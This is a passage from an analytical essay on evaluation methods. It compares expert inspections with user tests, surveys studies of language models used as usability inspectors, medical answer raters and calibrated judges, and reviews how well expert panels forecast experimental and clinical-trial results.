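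Karat, Campbell and Fiegel (1992) found the opposite at IBM, where user testing did better than walkthroughs. Gray and Salzman considered the experiment fairly well designed, with 48 participants and two products, but objected that the analysis ignored differences between individuals. Disputes like this discouraged further work. *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, an article on usability methods, calls the research that assesses them "in crisis for over a decade".

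### Seventeen teams and one hotel

In 2003, Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries persuaded 17 leading usability teams to evaluate the booking site of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Eight teams did expert reviews and nine ran user tests, and each team could report up to 50 problems. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) sorted the roughly 600 reports into 145 distinct problems. Both methods found 72 of these, expert reviews alone found 34, and user tests alone found 39.

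Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant difference between expert reviews and user tests in the problems they reported. The experts did miss 35% of the problems that user tests revealed (39 of 111), and 32% of their own reports counted as false alarms (34 of 106). But 54 problems appeared in only one team's report. Such a problem counts as a miss for the experts if it came from a user test and as a false alarm if it came from an expert review, whatever the merits of the two methods. If the method made no difference, about 25 of the 54 should have come from expert reviews and 29 from user tests. The actual numbers were 30 and 24, which is well within chance. The same calculation for problems that several teams had reported gave the same result.

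This is too weak to confirm their conclusion that the methods are equally good in these conditions. Seventeen teams are too few to rule out a modest difference, and seven of them reported 49 or 50 problems, so the limit may have kept them from reporting everything they found. The site had also been in daily use for about a year, and its developers had probably removed most of the obvious faults.

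Lauesen and Musgrove did find a difference in severity. Of the 31 problems that exactly one team called serious, 20 came from expert reviews, and they calculate a 3.8% chance of a split at least that skewed towards expert reviews. They suggest that experts have trouble judging how serious a problem is for an ordinary user. That is plausible, but they tested the pattern after noticing it in the data. The probability rises to about 7% if an equally large imbalance towards user tests would also have counted as a difference.

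Teams that used the same method also reported very different problems, and no problem appeared on all 17 lists. Ten teams noticed that guests had to look at separate screens to compare the promotional price with the normal one, but some rated the problem serious and others minor. The teams had chosen their own tasks and test users, which explains part of the variation. But evaluators can list different problems even when they analyse the same test. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen (2001) called this the evaluator effect.

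The evaluator effect complicates any count of false alarms. If a patient pauses for ten seconds before finding the dose, one observer may record a problem and another may not. An inspector's prediction of trouble there would then count as correct by the first observer's record and as a false alarm by the second's. User tests are better evidence than predictions because they record what users did, but a company should have at least two people analyse them.

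### Inspecting a design early

Lauesen and Musgrove expect experts to do much worse on early designs. Their rule of thumb is that an inspection of a mock-up finds about half of the problems users would have, and that about half of the problems it reports are false. The evaluators can't operate a mock-up, so they must guess how it will respond. The designer usually explains the screens first, so the evaluators no longer see them as a newcomer would. They also tend to judge one screen at a time instead of carrying out a task. For instance, every screen of the hospital app might look clear by itself, but a patient who opens the list of medicines can't find the way back to the letter.

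In the hotel comparison, by contrast, the experts could use a working site and act as their own test users, which may explain why they did about as well as the teams that ran user tests. A developer with only a mock-up can't reproduce those conditions, but can at least explain less of the design to the evaluators and give them realistic tasks as soon as any part of it works.

Expert inspection doesn't always take less work than a user test, either. Lauesen and Musgrove estimate that a simple test with three users takes 11 working hours, while two evaluators need 11.5 hours to inspect eight screens and explain their findings to a developer. Their estimates leave out the time it takes to find people and to fill a mock-up with realistic data. The test at Hewlett-Packard was much larger, at 199 hours, which accounts for much of the time that experts saved there. False alarms add to the work of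 inspection if developers try to fix them all. Experts can work through many screens in several hours, while users tire after about an hour, so experts are useful for covering a large product and users for checking the faults that would be expensive to fix.

Heuristic evaluation and user tests can also do harm at this stage. Greenberg and Buxton compare an early design to a sketch, which leaves many details unfinished because its purpose is to explore an idea. Both methods are mostly used to find problems, and an unfinished design has plenty. A conventional design will have fewer, even if the new one would eventually be more useful. A team may then abandon the new idea, or spend its time repairing the first design instead of comparing several. Greenberg and Buxton think, for example, that Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, an influential drawing program from 1963, would have done badly in a user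 test because of its complicated controls and poor display.

These examples are all ideas that succeeded. Greenberg and Buxton don't count the bad ideas that early testing rightly stopped, so they don't show how often testing does harm. They recommend critiques like those in architecture schools, where designers explain their choices and colleagues question them and suggest alternatives. Such explanations spoil a heuristic evaluation, which judges whether a newcomer can use the design, but a critique needs them because the panel is judging whether the idea is worth pursuing.

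### Language models as inspectors

Developers can now ask an AI model to do the inspection. Three studies from 2025 compared models with human experts, using screenshots and the ten usual heuristics. Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, evaluated a public website about mining. Zhong and colleagues evaluated two phone apps, one for renting flats and one for learning languages. Campos, Marques and Nakamura, in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, evaluated a student-built prototype for monitoring children in intensive care.

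| Study and inspector | Share of known problems found | Share of reports judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Guerino and colleagues: GPT-4o | 21% | 40% |
| Zhong and colleagues: GPT-4 | 75% | 34% |
| Zhong and colleagues: five experts per app | 60% | 6% |
| Campos and colleagues: GPT-4o | 41% | 18% |
| Campos and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 17% |
| Campos and colleagues: four experts | 57% | 8% |

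The percentages are not directly comparable between studies. Guerino and colleagues measured GPT-4o against 66 problems that three experts had already found, so finding a new problem could not raise its score. In the other two studies, the list of known problems also included those the models had correctly found. Guerino and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 24%, or 27 of 111 reports, but 43 of those 111 were duplicates. Of the 68 distinct reports, 40% were false.

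In the study by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 found 184 of the 246 problems, compared with 147 for the experts. Its higher count is partly due to its instructions, which required at least two problems for each heuristic, while the sample instructions to the experts set no minimum. GPT-4 also reported 95 things that the researchers did not consider problems, compared with 9 for the experts. Of the 14 most severe problems, GPT-4 found 9 and the experts found 10.

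Many of the models' false alarms came from guessing. In the intensive-care prototype, GPT-4o complained that the system gave no feedback after certain actions, which nobody can tell from a screenshot. Gemini reported that labels were badly aligned when they were not. In one of the phone apps, GPT-4 criticised the phone's Wi-Fi symbol as if it belonged to the app. The human experts' false alarms were more often personal preferences, such as wanting an extra search option. The models, like people who inspect a mock-up, could not try anything out, so these results partly reflect the use of screenshots.

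In all three studies, researchers decided which reports were false without testing users. The experts' false-report rates of 6% and 8% therefore can't be compared with the 54% in the studies from the 1990s, which checked reports against the difficulties users had. Specialists with the same training will accept many of one another's predictions, including some that are wrong. The models' rates could be too low for the same reason.

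In *Does GenAI Make Usability Testing Obsolete?*, Ebrahimi Pourasad and Maalej (2024) included user tests as well as an expert review. Their tool, UX-LLM, predicted problems in two iPhone apps partly by reading the source code. Its precision was 61% to 66% and its recall was 35% to 38%, so it missed most of the problems. They recommend it as a supplement for small teams, particularly for parts of an app that test users seldom reach.

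A model is also somewhat inconsistent from one run to the next. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt (2025) had GPT-4o evaluate 30 websites three times each. The model was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less consistent about how severe it was. Five runs of the same model still don't count as five evaluators in Nielsen and Landauer's formula, because the runs tend to miss the same problems.

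Newer models can operate an interface themselves, which removes one cause of the earlier false alarms. *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, explore working web pages in a browser and report the problems they found. An AI programming tool then revised the pages based on each report, and another model scored the pages before and after. The average score rose from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49. The gains suggest that developers can act on the reports, but the scores don't measure how many of the reported problems real users would have had.

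False alarms may persist as models improve. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of research papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the human reviewers but were less often correct. GPT-5.2 still did better overall than the top-rated human reviewer. Finding flaws in a paper differs from finding them in an interface, but in both cases someone has to sort the good points from the bad.

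The models are useful to a developer mainly because they find problems that experts miss. In the intensive-care study, the two models together found only 33 of the experts' 72 problems, but they added 55 that no expert had reported. Adding Gemini to the four experts raised the share of known problems found from 57% to 84%, while precision fell only from 92% to 88%. Since this takes only a few minutes of computing, it is worthwhile if someone has time to check the longer list.

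Checking the list with simulated users would be quicker still, but they behave too differently from real ones. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) warns that AI stand-ins can miss errors that people make and lead designers to fix problems that don't exist. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who did the same tasks with an AI assistant. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. When the researchers examined some of them as raters, they often gave higher ratings than people did. A simulated patient might therefore have no trouble with a design that would confuse a real patient who is impatient.

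## Panels that rate what an AI system produces

Experts can also judge what a system produces, such as the hospital app's rewritten letters. Researchers evaluate many medical AI systems by asking doctors to score answers to patients' questions.

### How a rubric rating works

The researchers collect questions and get answers from one or more AI systems, and often from people too. They remove anything that shows where an answer came from to keep raters who distrust AI from marking its answers down on principle, although some raters may still recognise the style. Each expert then scores the answers against a rubric, a list of qualities with a scale for each. The researchers average the scores and report how much the raters agreed, often using kappa or a similar statistic.

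*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) followed this design in Kenya. The researchers drew 507 written cases at random from a pool of 5,107 and collected responses from local clinicians and five AI models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Panels of doctors who did not know where the responses came from scored them from 1 to 5 in 11 areas, such as accuracy, safety and how well the advice suited local conditions.

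Most panels are small. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies of this type in health care, all but one of which tested ChatGPT. The panel had five or fewer members in 47 of the studies, and only one or two in 22 of those. The panels rated accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, but different studies used the same word for different things. Some defined "usefulness" as relevance, others as completeness and others as clarity. Five studies did not define their criteria.

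A high score from a competent panel is good evidence that the answers are correct and complete enough for the profession to accept. The score applies only to the questions and model versions the panel saw, and it doesn't show that patients can safely rely on the answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) is a blinded comparison of three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the largest share of clinically acceptable answers, but all three models made major safety errors, and the paper concludes that the results do not establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

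The panel can't observe what patients would have asked, what they understand or what they do next. Doctors often guess on patients' behalf. Of the 27 studies in Yang and colleagues' review that rated how understandable the answers were, at least 20 used only clinicians as raters.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated AI answers to patient-style questions. The doctors' scores differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all the models favourably. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that the doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. A company that used only doctors' scores to choose between versions of its app could therefore end up with letters that fewer patients can follow. The laypeople had an average age of about 25 and all had, or were studying for, a degree, so many hospital patients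 would probably find the answers harder to understand than they did.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University checked expert ratings of research ideas by having other researchers carry the ideas out. In their first study, 49 researchers contributed ideas in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced competing ideas on the same seven topics. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, rated its ideas more novel than the human ones.

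In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Participants chose topics they knew and then received an idea at random, without being told its source. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind, using a form similar to the first study's.

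| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, reviewers scored the AI ideas 1.17 points higher than the human ideas on effectiveness. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 0.66 points lower. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, so the first reviewers had fairly clearly overrated them relative to the human ideas. It is much less clear that the human ideas were better, because with 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. Most of those differences become significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent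 evidence about AI ideas in general.

The first reviewers had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". The later reviewers had results and could see, for example, that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did not do much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed high computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

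Some AI ideas were also impractical. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer in the first study had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an automated judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation this way. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

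The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. Perhaps a full paper made it easier to recognise similar earlier work, or a disappointing result lowered all of a reviewer's scores. Harsher reviewing in the second study can't fully explain the fall, since the novelty scores of human ideas hardly changed.

The first panel's average ratings for human ideas were close to those given after the experiment, except on the overall score. But the panel did poorly at predicting which individual ideas would succeed. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after the experiment was mostly weak, and for the excitement of AI ideas it was moderately negative. In this sample, a funder seeking exciting results would have done worse by backing the AI ideas rated most exciting than by choosing at random.

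The study has some weaknesses. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, though only one of them stopped because of the idea, which was too vague. Researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the other group), but reviewers judged both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas, and the quality of their code was the same. All the ideas were about prompting language models. Newer AI systems may have better ideas, but experts who judge those ideas on paper will still have to guess the results.

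At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the 43 researchers earned about $114,000 in total, while the reviews of their work cost about $9,000.

### Medical assistants with and without users

The experts in the research-idea studies lacked experimental results. In medicine, experts may judge an AI system's answer correctly and still not know whether a patient could have gotten that answer from the system or would have acted on it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start from a case someone has already put into words, and so skip the stage where patients must work out what to tell the system.

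In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested both stages. Three doctors wrote ten cases about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups, who read the cases as if they were the patient. Three groups used an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The trial ran from August to October 2024.

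When the researchers gave the models the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group did so 47% of the time, significantly more often than each of the AI groups. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People chose it in about 43%, with no significant difference between those who had AI and those who did not.

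Working from what people told them, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full case. The share of correct answers fell by at least another 34 points because people left the relevant condition out of their final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people chose to report, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the models'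 suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it doesn't easily explain why people without AI did better. The participants were also imagining an illness. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and answer follow-up questions about them, but may also be frightened and in pain.

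The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, but the scores did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which cases real people would find hard. Doctors who rated the models' answers to the full cases would probably have been too optimistic as well. They would learn more by rating real conversations, where they could see which questions went unasked, but they still wouldn't see what the person decided.

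The three models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. A larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared a search engine with the DeepSeek models V3 and R1. It had 6,360 participants and ended in July 2025. Its registry entry describes the design but not the findings.

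Other work on newer systems covers only part of the problem. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations in which the patient's symptoms emerge gradually. Even with brief instructions on how to respond, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right step. This matters because Bean and colleagues' participants often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about.

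Researchers also disagree about how to run such tests. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's health service, launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies in a set of cases written by clinicians. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, replied that the test resembled an exam, because the system had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. They tested five newer general-purpose models and blamed the format for the failures. If they are right, a panel can misjudge a system because the researchers collected the system's answers in an unnatural way.

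Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched all of the chatbot's conversations and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The result is encouraging because poor history-taking was one of the main failures in the 2024 trial. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off with the chatbot.

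### Ratings that agreed with results

Expert ratings are not always misleading. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya of an AI assistant that checks clinicians' work as they fill in a patient's record. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

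Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the assistant, and the odds for a treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the researchers estimated that the assistant multiplied the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rates, 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, are misleading because the groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group.

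This result is consistent with the experts' ratings. It is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the better diagnoses may have helped a little, but it rules out the large benefit a developer might have expected from the ratings. Part of the improvement in the experts' ratings may also have come from better records rather than better care, since the assistant helped write the documents the experts judged.

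The clinical officers often did not follow the assistant's advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 72% of cases. The assistant might have helped more if the officers had followed its advice, but nobody could have predicted how often they would from ratings of the advice alone.

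The safety ratings agreed with the trial's outcomes. The experts judged 4.2% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the assistant. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring, because the assistant could plausibly have had any effect from reducing the odds of such an event by 70% to almost doubling them.

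Agweyu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics. Clinicians using an almost identical tool kept more complete records, followed clinical standards more closely, and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. This supports the idea that better ratings accompany better care, but errors are only an indirect measure of patients' health. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can more easily attribute a change to an AI system if they measure something close to its output, but the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, have many other causes.

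An AI model's knowledge also helped its users in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, which may be why they gained so much more than the public did in Bean and colleagues' trial. The choice of cases may also have contributed to the larger gain, since rare diseases leave more room for help than common ones.

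However, medical training doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors with AI did only marginally better than doctors without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) also describes the early trials with clinicians as divergent. Developers have more reason to trust a good expert rating when their users are professionals than when they are patients, but the rating still doesn't show how large the benefit is.

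### Automated judges calibrated by experts

Experts can't read every answer a system gives to millions of users, so developers increasingly use AI models as judges. These judges have their own biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers of research papers focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do. One remedy is to calibrate the judge by adjusting it until its verdicts match an expert panel's.

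*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for this and applies it to AI answers about the news. The team interviewed senior experts about how they judge such answers and turned the interviews into written standards. Two other experts then independently labelled a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then adjusted an AI judge to match the labels as closely as possible and tested it on answers it had not seen.

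They measured agreement between the two experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. They evaluated the judge with the F1 score, which combines its precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| What they judged | Agreement between the experts (alpha) | Judge against the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
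| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns are not on the same scale because F1 does not correct for chance, so a judge with an F1 of 0.97 is not necessarily more reliable than experts with an alpha of 0.69.

Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI programming tools build judges without the experts' standards. The calibrated judge agreed well with the experts about which sources were bad (kappa 0.79), while the other two did not (0.03 and 0.30). This comparison favours the calibrated judge because the experts' categories defined a bad source, and the other two judges were built without those categories. Their low agreement shows that they applied different standards, which may or may not be worse. All five researchers work with Forum AI, which develops these judges, so they have an interest in the result.

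A calibrated judge learns the panel's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Suppose a panel reads 1,000 of the hospital app's letters and marks 200 as unsafe. Another 100 are unsafe because they contain a phrase that every doctor understands but many patients misread, and nobody on the panel notices. A judge that copies the panel perfectly has an F1 of 1 but approves those 100 letters. A better judge that flags exactly the 300 unsafe letters has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67 by the panel's labels, so its F1 is 0.8. A team that relied on F1 would choose the worse judge and might then use it on a million letters.

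Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that a different panel might have set different targets. They also acknowledge that settling every disagreement with a single label hides ambiguity. For example, if two pharmacists disagree about whether a sentence is clear, the final label used to train a judge marks it only as clear or unclear. The researchers plan to label such cases as ambiguous.

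A developer needs evidence from outside the panel to find mistakes that the panel and the judge share. The company with the app could plant known errors in some letters to see which ones both miss. It could also ask a second panel with a different background, such as community nurses or patients' relatives, to label a sample without seeing the first panel's labels. But planted errors reveal only the kinds of mistake the company has already thought of, and the second panel may miss the same mistakes as the first.

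The strongest check is to ask patients to read a random sample of approved letters and then say which tablets they would take and when. If 100 patients each read a different letter and all answer correctly, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of approved letters would mislead such patients. The sample has to include letters on which the judge and the panel agree, because teams naturally review disagreements first, and that won't reveal mistakes the judge and the panel share.

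Si and colleagues suggest training automated judges on the results of completed experiments, so that the judges learn which ideas worked rather than which ones experts liked. This would require running enough experiments to train the judges, and more later to check that they still work on new kinds of ideas.

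## Panels that forecast the results of experiments

Developers who can't afford an experiment may ask a panel to predict its result. Researchers have tested this approach by collecting experts' forecasts before an experiment's results were known and then comparing the forecasts with the results. The experts did well in some tests, but in others they would have scored better by declining to guess.

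### Fifteen ways to motivate people

One of the most favourable results comes from economics. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) compared academics' forecasts with the results of an experiment on nearly 10,000 online workers. The workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each worker was randomly assigned to one of 18 conditions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Some conditions offered a bonus for points, for example, while others raised money for charity or compared workers with their peers.

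The forecasters saw the average scores for three of the conditions: no bonus, a 1-cent bonus and a 10-cent bonus. They then predicted the average score for each of the other 15. Of the 314 economists and psychologists contacted, 208 gave a complete set of forecasts. To prevent leaks, DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at those 15 results until they had the academics' forecasts.

The average forecast missed by 94 points, or 5% of the average score, and its correlation with the results was 0.77. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and the average forecast beat 96% of them. A company could get most of this benefit with far fewer than 208 experts, because averaging cancels much of the individual error even in small groups. Groups of five missed by 114 points and groups of 20 by 99. On any one condition, 37% of the academics typically beat the average forecast, but they were mostly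 different people each time.

Choosing the academics by reputation would not have made the forecasts more accurate. Full professors were no more accurate than PhD students, and academics with more citations were slightly less accurate. It also didn't matter which field they worked in, whether they had published on the topic of a condition, or whether they had used the same pool of online workers in their own research. Accuracy on one condition was a better guide to accuracy on the others. Academics who came 100 points closer to the result on a simple bonus condition came about 9 points closer on the other conditions. Among non-experts, the same 100-point difference went with forecasts 30 points closer.

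The non-experts were undergraduates, business students and online workers. Their errors were larger, mainly because they expected too little effort overall. A quarter of the online workers put the average score at least 200 points too low. But they were as good as the academics at ranking the conditions. Individuals' rankings in all these groups correlated at about 0.4 with the true order, and the averaged forecasts reached 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the online workers. A company that only wants to know which of several reminders will work best might therefore learn as much from ordinary users as from professors.

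The three known scores made forecasting easier, because everyone could see from them roughly how hard people work at the task and how much their effort changes with pay. A panel that judges a new product seldom has such reference points, although its organisers could look for results from similar products.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a much wider range of research, with 53,298 forecasts across 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast again predicted the actual effect quite well, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field again made no difference to accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

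Experts may also stay optimistic when they receive contrary evidence. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports on a trial that found no effect. Forecasters expected too much of the treatment and didn't respond to information about a pilot. Those who called themselves experts in the area were particularly resistant to news that the treatment was ineffective.

### Scoring a probability

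Developers often want to know whether a trial will succeed, and experts answer with a probability. Researchers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If an expert gives one trial an 80% chance and it succeeds, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the same expert gives another trial a 70% chance and it fails, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The expert's average score for the two trials is 0.265.

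That is slightly worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.5² = 0.25 because the forecast is off by 0.5 whatever happens. Picking percentages at random scores 0.33 on average. To do worse than 0.25, experts have to be confident and wrong fairly often.

A score below 0.25 doesn't necessarily show insight into individual trials. If 30% of trials succeed, a person who knows only this base rate and forecasts 30% for every trial scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

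Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the trials that succeed. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an expert gave 70% and 40% to two trials that succeeded, and 60%, 30% and 20% to three that failed. The success has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all five forecasts would leave the AUC at 0.83, because it depends only on their order.

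### Two studies of cancer trials

Jonathan Kimmelman, who studies research ethics at McGill University, and his colleagues asked 137 oncologists to forecast whether ongoing randomised trials would achieve their main goal. Each oncologist forecast five trials in their own specialty, which was lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer. Their individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.29. Pooling the forecasts improved this to 0.25, no better than always forecasting a 50% chance of success. A rule based on how often past trials had succeeded scored 0.19.

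The oncologists gave the trials a 34% chance of success on average, below the 40% that succeeded, but they couldn't tell which trials would succeed. The AUC was 0.52 for individuals and 0.43 for the pooled forecasts, both close to chance. Kimmelman told The ASCO Post, in *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, that the experts would have done better to abstain.

A later study by some of the same researchers gave a more encouraging result. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. They randomly assigned about half of the specialists to a short training exercise, in which the specialists forecast five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. The average Brier score was 0.21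 with the training and 0.22 without it. The AUC was 0.73 with the training and 0.70 without it, which means that for a pair of trials, one successful and one unsuccessful, the experts gave the successful trial the higher forecast about seven times in ten.

The training can't explain why these experts did better than the earlier group, because those who didn't receive it did almost as well. Chance may explain much of the difference. There were about 15 trials, five in each of three specialties, and about six succeeded. With so few outcomes, a panel with no skill could easily get a pooled AUC anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Asking more oncologists about the same trials wouldn't narrow that range. The first study's pooled Brier score was also imprecise, and its plausible range of 0.16 to 0.36 includes the second study's scores.

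The type of cancer may matter too. Perhaps earlier research gave stronger clues about the breast and blood cancer trials, or those trials differed more in quality. This is a guess, because neither study varied only the type of cancer. Kimmelman also said stronger incentives for accuracy might have changed the first result.

The second study provides the stronger evidence on discrimination because it covers more trials. Its Brier scores are less impressive. Doussau and colleagues compared them with the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score, but a base-rate rule might have done just as well as the panel.

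### Investigators who forecast their own trials

The people who run a trial know more about it than anyone else, but they also want it to succeed. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked lead investigators for three probabilities soon after they had registered a trial: that its main result would be statistically significant in the treatment's favour, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on time. Investigators from 740 trials replied. By 2019, 104 of those trials had a main result, and more had data on recruitment and timing.

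| Event | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate rule's Brier score | Investigators' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant main result (104 trials) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time (536 trials) | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The base-rate rule gave every trial the same probability, taken from the record of other trials. It predicted recruitment and timing far better than the investigators did, even though these were the two matters they controlled most.

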